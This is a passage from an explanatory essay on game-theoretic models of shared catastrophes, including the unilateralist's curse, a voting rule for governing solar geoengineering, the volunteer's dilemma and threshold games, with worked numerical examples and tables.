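Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor then carries out the harmful act 16% of the time. With five actors, somebody does so 58% of the time, and with ten, 82%. Each actor is as likely to guess too low as too high, but only the highest estimate matters, and it tends to get further from the truth as the group grows. It averages about +0.16 with five actors and about +0.54 with ten. The average of all the estimates would instead get more accurate with more actors. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder has usually overestimated what the item was worth.

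The formula has the same form as for accidents, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, but here p, the probability of a mistake, depends on how harmful the act is. With ten actors and the same errors, an act worth −2 goes ahead 21% of the time and an act worth −3 only 1.3%. If the errors were three times as large, the act worth −3 would go ahead 82% of the time. The curse therefore mostly produces moderate harm, because even the most optimistic judge can usually see that a very bad idea is bad. It can produce a catastrophe when the spread of estimates is about as large as the harm, which is most likely for a disaster that has never happened.

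### Blocking, and errors that people share

The reverse of the curse occurs when any one actor can block an initiative. The most pessimistic judge then decides, so good initiatives fail too often. If an initiative is worth +1 and five actors with the same errors as before each have a veto, at least one blocks it 58% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about whether a resolution would do good.

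The mirror case matters for safety because a shared dyke fails if even one village sincerely believes the sea will not rise. Vetoes can remedy the original curse, but they also block good acts. With five vetoes, an act worth −1 goes ahead only if all five actors overestimate it, which happens about once in ten thousand times, but more than half of the acts worth +1 are blocked.

These figures assume independent errors. Shared errors weaken the curse, just as they make accidents rarer when any one actor can cause them, but they also make voting less useful. The table gives the probability that an act worth −1 goes ahead when part of the variance in each actor's error comes from a shared source.

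| Share of the variance in common | One actor | Five, any of whom can act | Ten, any of whom can act | Five, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 58% | 82% | 3% |
| Half | 16% | 41% | 54% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

A large majority is therefore weak evidence if its members formed their opinion in the same way. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% follow one guru. Anyone who disagrees with the guru looks like a lone dissenter, even if the other 10% follow many different teachers and reached the same conclusion separately. The agreement of the 10% may then be better evidence than that of the 90%.

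### Three ways to restrain the optimist

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone who wants to serve the common good and could act for everyone or block everyone should become less likely to do so alone, by just enough to remove the expected excess of action or obstruction. Their paper describes three ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to talk. If they share their evidence and reasoning, they may come to agree, and even if they don't, each will have a better estimate. In the example with five actors, acting on the average of all five estimates would reduce the chance of the harmful act from 58% to 1.3%. But the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. A scientist who has found out how to make a virus more contagious can't safely ask everyone in the field whether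 to publish.

An actor can also correct for the curse without coordinating with the others. An actor's choice matters only if none of the others acts, which suggests that they all found the act less attractive. The actor should therefore estimate what the act is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. Sensible bidders similarly bid less than their own estimate of an item's value. Suppose the true values of possible acts are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. A lone actor should then act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. If four actors follow this rule, the chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead falls from 50% to 9%, while an act worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

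If the actors' evidence is too crude for them to set a higher bar for acting, they may have to hold back at random. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, describe actors who each see either a green light for "act" or a red light for "refrain". Each light is right only 75% of the time. Suppose there are five actors, and that good and bad acts are equally common and equally important. If everyone with a green light acts, 99.9% of the good acts go ahead, but so do 76% of the bad ones. If each actor acts on a green light only 43% of the time, 86% of the good acts and 43% of the bad ones go ahead, and the expected benefit rises by about 80%. To work out how often to act, each actor needs to know roughly how many others there are and how reliable everyone's evidence is. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that people will seldom manage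 the calculation.

The last suggestion is deference. An actor may still believe the act is good but let somebody else decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest of the five may act, the chance of the harmful act falls to 16%, since there is only one judge again. Deferring to existing laws and institutions is more realistic, as is holding a vote among all who could act. If no vote is possible, each actor can imagine one and act only if they think a majority would approve. The table compares the rules for five actors with independent errors. For the third row, the paper's formula gives a bar of about 1.13.

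| How the five decide | An act worth −1 goes ahead | An act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 99.99% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any one may act on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Any one may block | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting does nearly as well as sharing all the evidence, and the actors only have to count votes. Deciding who gets a vote is harder. A vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the act so bad that they never acquired the means, which biases the result towards acting. It also leaves out the millions of people the act may affect. But it may seem unfair to give a vote to a nation that intends to act whatever the result.

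### The record of people who acted alone

The strongest objection to the principle comes from its own proponents, who admit that it might well have done harm if people had always followed it. Much of what we now call progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of them. The 2013 version of the paper uses the example of Galileo. Under the principle, he should perhaps have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication Bostrom and colleagues call embarrassing. The published version drops Galileo but discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access presumably thought the papers should stay secret, so he would have lost a vote among them.

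"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies. People may remember those who did good by acting alone better than those who did harm. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. Scholars in past centuries may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by pushing them to act more. The 2013 paper adds that humanity may just have been lucky, because its pursuit of science and innovation was in effect one long bet that could have turned out well even if it was unwise.

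The last two explanations have different practical implications. People should adopt the principle now if the good record was luck, but doing so would make things worse if the curse was offsetting excessive deference and people are still too deferential. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires, in which case adding a conscious rule would make them conform too much. Bostrom and colleagues think that scientists, at least, have become less deferential since the Enlightenment, because they now win prizes for originality and for being first.

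*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws a stronger conclusion from the same record. It lists people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. The paper argues that dissenters already face punishment, lost funding and pressure to be loyal, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, it argues that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning loners are a minor part of the problem. It concludes that opponents of a project should argue about the specific harm they expect.

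But some of these examples have little to do with the curse, which arises among people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Tubman and the slaveholders did not share a goal, and neither did Schindler and the Nazis. Another reader of the essay makes this point about Ellsberg, since many of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Semmelweis is a better example, because the other doctors also wanted their patients to live. The historical record is also a poor guide to catastrophes. A bad idea in medicine or astronomy did limited damage, and people could eventually correct it, so a society could tolerate many failures for each great success. That reasoning fails for an act that could kill a large part of humanity, because if such an act had gone wrong, few people would be left to keep a record.

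Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that societies already handle most cases well. Suppose a computer search turns up a promising molecule against malaria and also warns of side effects. The curse implies that the researcher should hesitate, since many others are running similar searches and the most optimistic one will go ahead. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages that test for side effects. Markets similarly depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas are in fact worthless. In both examples, other people can check the act before it does much damage, so the first actor doesn't decide for everyone.

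By this argument, individual restraint matters most where no such checks exist. Armstrong names new technologies, poorly regulated fields and risks of rare but extreme harm. Leaded petrol is an example from the 1920s, when governments had little ability to detect or control pollution. A more recent example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. The usual scientific reviews were not set up to weigh a small chance of a very large disaster. Armstrong adds that there is little data on such risks, so experts have to rely on models and reach very different conclusions about very large harms. Armstrong puts future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

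Deferring to the group seems most sensible where the first act settles the matter. Anyone considering such an act should treat the fact that nobody else who could have acted has done so as evidence against acting. The case for deference is weak where others can test, stop or reverse what one person starts, and the historical record counts against it there.

### The nation that wants the most

In the unilateralist's curse, the actors disagree because some of them are mistaken. Actors may also disagree because an act affects them differently, even if they all understand it perfectly. Russia and India, for instance, might want different temperatures, and sharing evidence would not change that.

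Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, models this problem with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known method would put reflective particles into the stratosphere. Volcanoes do the same on a smaller scale, and after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991 the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Weitzman cites an estimate that enough particles to offset the warming projected for this century would cost around $8 billion a year, far less than cutting emissions would. Cutting emissions suffers from free riding, since each country would rather that others paid. Geoengineering may suffer from the opposite problem, which Weitzman calls free driving, where one actor can cheaply impose its preferred level of something on everyone.

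The model has n nations. Nation i prefers a level xᵢ of geoengineering, and y is the level that all of them actually get. A citizen's loss grows in a straight line with the distance between the two, but more steeply on one side:

loss = λ(y − xᵢ) if y is at or above xᵢ

loss = (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y) if y is below xᵢ.

The loss is zero at xᵢ, where the function's graph has a kink. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how bad too much is relative to too little. Weitzman assumes that λ is greater than 1/2 because overdoing geoengineering seems more dangerous than underdoing it. He somewhat arbitrarily suggests 3/4, which makes a unit too much three times as bad as a unit too little.

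Now suppose that geoengineering costs nothing, and that any nation can add particles but none can remove them. As long as y is below the highest preferred level, the nation that prefers that level will add more. Once y reaches it, no nation wants to add more. The unilateral outcome is therefore the maximum of the xᵢ, which is too much for every nation that prefers a lower level.

To find the best level for everyone together, Weitzman adds up the losses of all citizens. Let F(y) now be the share of people who want y or less. Raising the level by a small amount costs each of them λ per unit, and benefits each of the others by 1 − λ per unit. The total loss therefore changes, per person and per unit, by

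λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)) = F(y) − (1 − λ).

Raising the level reduces the total loss as long as F(y) is less than 1 − λ. The optimum is therefore the level at which F(y), the share of people who want no higher level, reaches 1 − λ.

Weitzman's theorem is that a simple voting rule leads to the same level. Raising the level requires at least a share λ of the votes, and lowering it requires at least 1 − λ. With λ = 3/4, three quarters of the voters must agree to any increase, but one quarter can force a reduction. A level is optimal if and only if no other level can defeat it under this rule. This is because the share of voters who want a small increase, 1 − F(y), exceeds λ exactly when F(y) is less than 1 − λ, which is also when the increase reduces the total loss. If too much and too little are equally bad, λ is 1/2, and the rule becomes ordinary majority voting, which selects the level that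 the middle voter prefers.

The table covers five equally large nations that prefer levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with λ = 3/4. The losses are totals for one citizen of each nation.

| Level | Total loss | Votes to raise it by 1 (75% needed) | Votes to lower it by 1 (25% needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 2.5 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 4.75 | 20% | 60% |
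| 5 | 7.5 | 0% | 80% |

Without rules, the five nations get level 5, because the fifth nation can impose it. Under the voting rule they get level 2, where the total loss is smallest. From level 1, four of the five nations vote to go up to 2, but only three vote to go from 2 to 3, which is too few. From level 3, two nations vote to go down to 2, which is enough. A simple majority rule would lead to level 3 instead.

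In this example, free driving is twice as bad as no geoengineering, since the total loss is 7.5 at level 5 and 3.75 at level 0. That depends on λ. The total loss is 10λ at level 5 and 15(1 − λ) at level 0, so a ban is better than free driving only if λ is above 0.6. If too much and too little geoengineering were equally bad, these nations would do better to let the fifth choose the level than to ban geoengineering.

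### What the voting rule assumes

Weitzman calls the assumptions very strong and the proposal almost surely naive. Every citizen of every nation must have the same λ, and losses must rise linearly, or counting votes doesn't measure harm. If each unit of excess hurts the first nation ten times as much as it hurts the others, perhaps because its harvests depend on the monsoon, level 1 is best for the five nations together, but 80% of the votes would still be for raising it to 2.

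The result also requires that nations disagree only about the amount. But the particles' effects depend on where and when they are released, as researchers at Columbia University stress on the university's climate news site, State of the Planet (2025). Two nations that want equally strong cooling might therefore still disagree about the latitude or season of release, and once there are several things to choose, there may be no arrangement that defeats all others.

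Weitzman also doesn't give a good reason why a nation would submit to the vote. In the example, the rule reduces the first four nations' losses by 6 in total but raises the fifth nation's loss from 0 to 0.75. If the fifth stays out, the outcome is level 5 again, whatever the others decide. The other four could easily afford to compensate it. But Weitzman thought that geoengineering might be slightly easier to govern than emissions because nobody would have to negotiate over who pays, and compensation would require that negotiation.

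### How many countries could act alone

Weitzman wrote that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could geoengineer the planet "if unopposed". Many critics think this condition would almost never hold. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) criticises the model for leaving out sanctions and attempts to counteract the cooling.

In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) examine a large, rapid programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. They estimate its direct cost at tens of billions of dollars a year. It would require a hundred or more aircraft that can carry heavy loads to high altitudes, and no such aircraft exists. Only ten countries have the industry to build them: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The aircraft would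 also need bases in or near the tropics on both sides of the equator.

Horton and his co-authors think that only the United States and China could keep such a programme going against strong opposition. China could, for instance, stop selling India the ingredients that its large drug industry depends on. Horton writes in SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (2024) that a country that geoengineered alone would almost certainly soon face sanctions and other penalties, while the benefits would take years to arrive and would go to the whole world. He therefore finds it easier to imagine a powerful country looking for partners than acting alone.

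The objection shows that a small country or a billionaire is unlikely to set the world's temperature. It does less to refute the model, because even if fewer actors can geoengineer, the rest still have no say. If only the second and fourth of the five nations could geoengineer, and neither could stop the other, the world would get level 4. If each could stop the other, the result might be no geoengineering or a dangerous confrontation. Horton and his co-authors think nobody can know in advance how a dispute between the United States and China would end.

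The paper's historical evidence also suggests that opposition can take a long time to work. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France announced only in 1974 that it would move its tests underground, and China did so in 1980, even though both superpowers wanted the atmospheric tests to end. The paper counts this as a case in which the superpowers got their way, and eventually they did. But a country that kept up a geoengineering programme for eleven or seventeen years against everyone else's wishes would have changed the climate for all of them in the meantime.

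The list of ten countries also applies only to a programme that its authors consider too extreme to be sensible. A slower or smaller programme would need fewer aircraft, and one near the poles might not need such unusual aircraft. Ocean Visions' *State of Approach* gives the usual height for releasing the particles as 16 to 25 kilometres, but gives a minimum of only 12 to 13 kilometres near the poles, where the stratosphere starts lower.

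Another version of the objection is that the estimated price is too low. A researcher interviewed for *Exploring global climate intervention experiments* said that the expensive part would be the satellites, models and observation networks needed to track the particles and their effects, not the aircraft. This monitoring could raise the cost enormously for a country that wanted to do the job properly. A desperate or reckless country could leave most of it out, so the extra expense deters careful actors more than careless ones.

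A country's ability to act alone can affect the outcome even if no country ever does so. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) argues that if a country badly harmed by warming can credibly threaten to start geoengineering alone, others may join it in a common programme to gain some control over the outcome. The result could be better than free driving but still involve more geoengineering than most countries wanted.

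Much depends on which countries join. In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues simulated 1,833 scenarios in which groups of at most four countries chose how much to cool the planet and where to release the particles. In their earlier work, a country acting alone raised climate risk, especially in the tropics, but in these simulations some small groups did almost as well as the whole world acting together. The best groups were those whose populations lived, on average, between the equator and 15 degrees north, because the choices that suited people there also suited most of the world. In the preliminary results, groups with several major powers also tended to do well, except those that included both the United States and China.

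## When one actor is enough to prevent the catastrophe

With solar geoengineering, the nation that does the most can set the temperature for all the others and harm them by doing so. In other situations, everyone benefits if one actor steps in. If one witness calls an ambulance, the victim gets help even if no one else calls. A catastrophe that any one actor can prevent is easy to avoid if preventing it requires no sacrifice. Otherwise, everyone would rather leave it to somebody else, and adding possible rescuers can make a disaster more likely.

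### Abstainers and rescuers

Some harms happen only if everyone takes part, so one of the four farms can save their shared well by leaving its pump off. Likewise, when a committee must decide unanimously, one member can stop a disastrous proposal. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) gives a committee member's veto and a bystander's decision to help a victim as examples of the same game. In the bystander's case, however, the harm happens unless somebody steps in.

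Both versions have the same payoffs, but adding an actor has a different effect in each. A fifth witness is one more person who could call for help, whereas a fifth farm may pump as much water as the one that abstained. Four farms could then drain the well again, so two of the five would have to abstain to save it. One actor's abstention protects the group only as long as nobody can take that actor's place. The farm also has to leave its pump off all summer, while a witness only has to make one phone call.

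If a phone call costs nothing, a witness who calls is never worse off, and is better off if nobody else has called, so even slight doubt about the others is reason to call. Now suppose, as before, that calling costs a witness 4 and a rescue is worth 10 to each of them. A witness who expects the others to stay silent should call and get 6, while one who expects somebody else to call should stay silent and get 10. Silence from all four is not an equilibrium, because any one of them would gain by calling. The any-one-can-prevent game therefore differs from the candle house, where it is stable for everyone to be reckless. If calling cost more than 10, however, no self-interested witness would call unless the others paid them to, even though a rescue is worth 40 to the four of them together.

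### Chicken

With only two witnesses, each gets the following payoffs.

| This witness | The other calls | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 6 | 6 |
| Stays silent | 10 | 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face, but if neither does, both may die. Calling for help corresponds to swerving.

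In the candle house, each tenant wants to do the same as the neighbour, while in Chicken each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Trust therefore has the opposite effect in Chicken, since a witness who trusts the other to call has a reason not to. If neither witness randomises, there are two equilibria, and in each exactly one witness calls. Both witnesses prefer either equilibrium to a disaster, but each would rather the other called.

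If the two witnesses can talk, they can settle fairly who calls. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes two players who can each lobby to avert a disastrous outcome. A player who lobbies alone gets 6, each gets 8 if both lobby, and each gets 2 if neither does. Lobbying together is not an equilibrium, since each would rather leave the work to the other, but the players can agree on a plan that neither would gain by breaking. With the same payoffs, the witnesses could toss a coin to decide who calls, and each would get 8 on average. The loser has no reason to back out, because the winner will stay silent and the loser would then get 2 instead of 6.

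### The volunteer's dilemma

Strangers at the scene of an accident seldom toss a coin to decide who will help. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses what happens when any number of actors have to choose without such an arrangement. Let c be the cost of acting and b the benefit to each actor if at least one of them acts, with c smaller than b. If nothing distinguishes the actors, it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which each does nothing with the same probability s.

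An actor who acts gets b − c for certain. One who stands by gets b unless all n − 1 others stand by too, which has probability sⁿ⁻¹, so standing by is worth b(1 − sⁿ⁻¹). Actors will only leave their choice to chance if both options are worth the same. This gives

sⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, or s = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)).

The probability that nobody acts is sⁿ, which is

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

The term sⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that an actor is decisive. In equilibrium it equals c/b for any group size, so each actor must be less likely to act as the group grows. The table shows the result for c/b = 0.1. For comparison, the last column assumes that everyone tries to act but each has an independent 10% chance of failing by accident.

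| Actors | Each stands by | Average number who act | Nobody acts | All fail by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 2.1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 77% | 2.3 | 7.7% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 98% | 2.3 | 9.8% | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

Extra actors add safety when failures are independent accidents, because each actor's failure rate stays at 10% however many actors there are. In the volunteer's dilemma, each actor's failure rate rises with group size, and the risk that nobody acts approaches c/b, which is 10% here. In a group of ten, more than two actors volunteer on average, although one would be enough, and there is still a 7.7% chance that nobody does.

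Real actors may both shirk and make mistakes. Suppose the cost of trying is still a tenth of the benefit, but each attempt fails 5% of the time. A lone actor always tries, so the risk of disaster is 5%. By the same reasoning as before, the risk is 1.1% with two actors, 3.4% with three, 5% with four and 8.2% with ten. Adding a second actor therefore reduces the risk, but adding a third and fourth cancels the gain. This is one reason to doubt that more guards always make a nuclear site safer.

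Diekmann also noted that the actors do very badly in equilibrium. Each can expect only b − c, which they could get by acting every time. If b is 10 and c is 1, each expects 1 less than if someone else were certain to act, whether there are two actors or ten. With two, 0.9 of this loss comes from the cost of acting and 0.1 from the risk of disaster. With ten, 0.23 comes from the cost of acting and 0.77 from the risk of disaster. The actors are no worse off in the larger group, but the victim, who cannot make the call, is almost eight times as likely to get no help.

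Diekmann linked the result to what the psychologists Darley and Latané had called diffusion of responsibility. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments do find that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but they usually don't find that larger groups fail more often.

### One known volunteer

The volunteer's dilemma has n other equilibria, one for each actor, in which that actor always acts and the rest always stand by. The group then always prevents the catastrophe, and only one actor bears the burden. But all the actors must know who that is, which is why it helps to name someone in advance.

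Coordination helps even if only some of the actors can agree among themselves. Konrad (2025), in *Multiple teams and the volunteer's dilemma*, divides the possible volunteers into small teams that coordinate internally but not with each other. If coordination is free, the group's total payoff depends only on the number of teams. For example, ten people with b = 10 and c = 1 can expect a total payoff of 90 if each decides alone. If they form two teams of five, and each team draws lots for who would act, the expected total rises to 98 and the risk that nobody acts falls from 7.7% to 0.04%, because each member bears only a fifth of the team's cost on average. Konrad adds that very large teams can be a mistake if coordination gets harder as they grow.

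In the equilibrium where actors leave their choice to chance, the actor who loses more by acting acts more often. Suppose calling for help lowers one witness's payoff by 1 and the other's by 5, while a rescue is still worth 10 to each. The first witness is indifferent between calling and staying silent only if the second stays silent 10% of the time, and the second is indifferent only if the first stays silent 50% of the time. The witness who loses 1 therefore calls half the time, and the one who loses 5 calls 90% of the time. This is hard to believe, and *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* reports that experimental data appear to contradict it. The data fit better with Schelling's theory of focal points, in which people settle on whichever solution stands out.

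Sometimes it also matters how much the volunteer does. A best-shot good is a shared benefit whose level is set by the largest individual contribution. Varian gives the example of a city with several walls, where only the highest one counts. The two agents from before both value a working system at 10 but pay 1 and 5 per unit of effort. When the lower effort determined reliability, the system worked half the time. If the higher effort determines it, the agent with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, just as when efforts add up, and the system works 90% of the time. This is still less than the 95% that would maximise their combined payoff, because the agent doing the work ignores what the other gains. That agent may also be the wrong one, since an agent who values the system more can have a higher ratio than one who could do the work at lower cost.

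Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that every best-shot equilibrium has a single contributor, who could be any of several actors unless the actors differ enough. In their example, a player's payoff is the money they keep multiplied by the level of the shared good, and a sole contributor does best to spend half their income. If two players have 8 each, either may contribute 4. The contributor then gets 4 × 4 = 16, and the other gets 8 × 4 = 32. If one player has more than twice as much as the other, only the richer one contributes.

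Because of this, a gift can benefit both players and settle which of them will contribute. A player who expects to be the contributor can give half of their 8 to the other, who then has 12 and spends 6 on the shared good. The giver's payoff rises from 16 to 4 × 6 = 24, and the recipient's from 32 to 6 × 6 = 36.

### Waiting for the cheapest volunteer

So far all the actors have chosen at the same time. In *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) let them wait to see whether somebody else acts first. Everyone gains equally from the good, but the actors have different costs of providing it, and each knows only their own. Those with higher costs wait longer, so the actor with the lowest cost provides it.

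In a simple version of this game, each day of delay does every actor the same damage, and we can measure the cost of acting in days of delay. An actor who waits a little longer suffers a little more delay, but escapes the cost of acting if somebody else steps forward in that time. In equilibrium the two balance. If costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 day, an actor with cost c is prepared to wait

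(n − 1)(−ln(1 − c) − c) days.

If the cost is half a day, that comes to about 5 hours with one other actor and 42 hours with nine. Each actor is much more reluctant in the larger group, but somebody acts sooner because ten actors probably include one whose cost is close to zero. In the table, the loss per actor is the delay plus an equal share of the volunteer's cost.

| Actors | Average delay, costs of 0 to 1 day | Loss per actor | Average delay, costs of 1 to 2 days | Loss per actor |
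|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 12 hours | none | 36 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 10 | 2 hours | 2.2 hours | 23.6 hours | 26.2 hours |
| 100 | 14 minutes | 14 minutes | 24 hours | 24.2 hours |

If acting would burden every member at least as much as a day of delay, larger groups take longer to act. Being able to wait and see whether someone else acts is therefore not enough to make larger groups safer. They also need a chance of including someone for whom acting is almost no burden.

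The same holds when actors with private costs choose only once. In a very large group, the probability that nobody acts approaches the lowest possible cost divided by the benefit. If costs can lie anywhere between zero and the benefit, nobody acts 25% of the time with two actors, 14% with ten and 3% with a hundred. If everyone's cost is a tenth of the benefit, the risk instead rises towards 10% as the group grows, as before.

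Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, prove that with private costs the average actor is always better off in a larger group, even when success becomes less likely. Similarly, in the right half of the table, the loss per actor falls while the delay grows, because each actor is less likely to be the one who has to act. But for people who would suffer from the catastrophe and cannot prevent it, only the delay or the risk of failure matters.

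Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) point out in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* that when everyone knows everyone's costs, any actor can be the one who volunteers in an equilibrium of a waiting game without an end, even the one least suited to the job. A time limit settles who volunteers. Suppose a sea wall would be worth 1 a year to each of two countries over the next ten years, and would cost the first country 2 to build and the second 5. The second country won't build after year 5, when fewer than five years of benefits remain, but the first is willing until year 8. From year 5 on, the first knows that it has to build the wall itself, so it does so at once. Shortly before year 5, the second therefore prefers to wait, and the first, knowing this, builds then too. The same argument applies at each earlier point, so the first country builds at the start. In their model, actors are also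 more likely to volunteer if they are impatient or have a long future ahead of them, which is why professors close to retirement are less likely to chair their department.

A deadline can also give actors a reason not to find out what preventing a catastrophe would cost them. *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath 2011) describes two people who can each learn for free what a task would cost them, and can see whether the other has done so. If neither volunteers by the deadline, a random draw decides who does the task. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 1 or 6, and waiting until the deadline costs each person 1. If neither knows their own cost, both wait for the draw and expect to lose 2.75. If only one finds out, that person volunteers at once if the cost is 1, and expects to lose 2.5. The other expects to lose only about 1.4 by staying ignorant, compared with about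 1.8 by finding out too. Morath mentions governments, which can hire experts to estimate what an international public good would cost them. A government that found it could prevent a disaster cheaply might have to do so.

### Other ways for larger groups to do better

The effect of group size can also reverse if actors care about each other. If each counts the benefit to all n actors, nb replaces b in Diekmann's formula. When the cost of acting is a tenth of the individual benefit, the risk that nobody acts then falls from 0.6% with ten actors to 0.09% with a hundred, whereas among selfish actors it rises from 7.7% to 9.8%.

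Some people would rather do a good deed themselves than leave it to others. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put between 15% and 36% of their experimental subjects in this category, depending on the cost and on whether the group learned who had helped. But a few such enthusiasts may not lower the risk that nobody acts. Suppose each actor has a 15% chance of being an enthusiast, and the rest are selfish with the same costs as above. In groups of up to fifteen, the selfish actors volunteer just enough less to keep the risk the same as it would be without enthusiasts. In a group of twenty, the selfish actors never volunteer, but the risk is 3.9%, compared with 8.9% without enthusiasts. In a group of a hundred, it is almost zero. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, finds a similar pattern when people dislike unknown odds. Small groups may do worse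 as they grow, but in large ones some people always volunteer, so success is certain.

Volunteers may also reduce each other's burden. For instance, an employer who could retaliate against one whistleblower would struggle to retaliate against fifty. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models this with a benefit of 1 and a loss to each volunteer of c if there is one, c² if there are two, and so on. At c = 0.1, the risk that nobody acts falls from about 0.01% with two actors to 0.0001% with ten. At c = 0.4, it rises from 4.4% to 9.3%, even though two volunteers together lose less than one would alone.

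## Catastrophes that take several actors, and unknown thresholds

One volunteer can prevent the disaster in the volunteer's dilemma, and one tenant can cause it in the candle house. Many shared dangers fall between these cases. A fishery, for instance, can survive some overfishing but not an unlimited amount. One actor's choice then changes the outcome only if the others bring the group right to the threshold, and cooperation depends heavily on whether anyone knows where that threshold is.

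### Ten farms and a well

Suppose ten farms share a well that runs dry if at least five of them irrigate. Here k is 5, so at least six farms must abstain to keep the well from running dry. Irrigating earns a farm 4, and every farm loses 10 if the well runs dry.

| Farms that irrigate | The well | Would an irrigating farm gain by stopping? | Would an abstaining farm gain by starting? |
|---|---|---|---|
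| 0 to 3 | Survives | No | Yes |
| 4 | Survives | No | No |
| 5 | Runs dry | Yes | Yes |
| 6 to 9 | Runs dry | No | Yes |
| 10 | Runs dry | No | – |

A farm is decisive if exactly four of the others irrigate. When four farms irrigate in total, each of the six abstainers is decisive and would lose 6 by starting, so the arrangement is stable. When eight irrigate, four of them would have to stop together to save the well. A farm that stopped alone would lose 4 without saving it, so the number irrigating rises towards ten. There are also 210 ways to choose the six farms that abstain, and every farm would rather be one of the four that irrigate.

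If the farms can't agree on who abstains, each has to guess how likely it is to be decisive. Suppose each of the other nine abstains with probability q, independently. A farm is then decisive with probability

126 q⁵(1 − q)⁴.

The chance that a farm's choice is decisive is never more than 26%, whatever q is. A farm gives up 4 by abstaining and can save 10, so it needs a 40% chance of being decisive, and none will abstain if it has to guess what the others will do. If irrigating earned only 1, a 10% chance would be enough, and abstaining would be worthwhile whenever q was between about 33% and 77%. Below 33%, a farm expects too few others to abstain for its own restraint to help. Above 77%, it expects the others to save the well without it. Trust in the others therefore encourages a farm to abstain up to a point and then discourages it, which combines the candle house with Chicken. If every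 farm abstains 77% of the time, none gains by changing, and the well survives about 94% of the time.

### A known threshold

The danger often depends on a total, such as the world's emissions, rather than on the number of actors. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) starts with a game from an experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players have €40 each. If they contribute at least €120 between them, each keeps the rest of their money. Otherwise, each has a 90% chance of losing it. Everyone giving €20 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone giving nothing, which leaves each player with an expected €4.

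Barrett argues that players who could sign a treaty would easily reach the better equilibrium. If one of the six withdraws, the other five can cut their total contribution to €84, because the one who left will then pay the missing €36. Paying leaves that player with €4, which is worth no less on average than a 10% chance of keeping €40, but is less than the €20 the player would have kept by staying. The other five keep €23.20 each.

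This assumes that the treaty's members can commit first, which Barrett justifies on the grounds that treaties are binding under international law. If the departing player could instead commit to paying nothing, the other five would do best to pay €24 each, and leaving would be very profitable.

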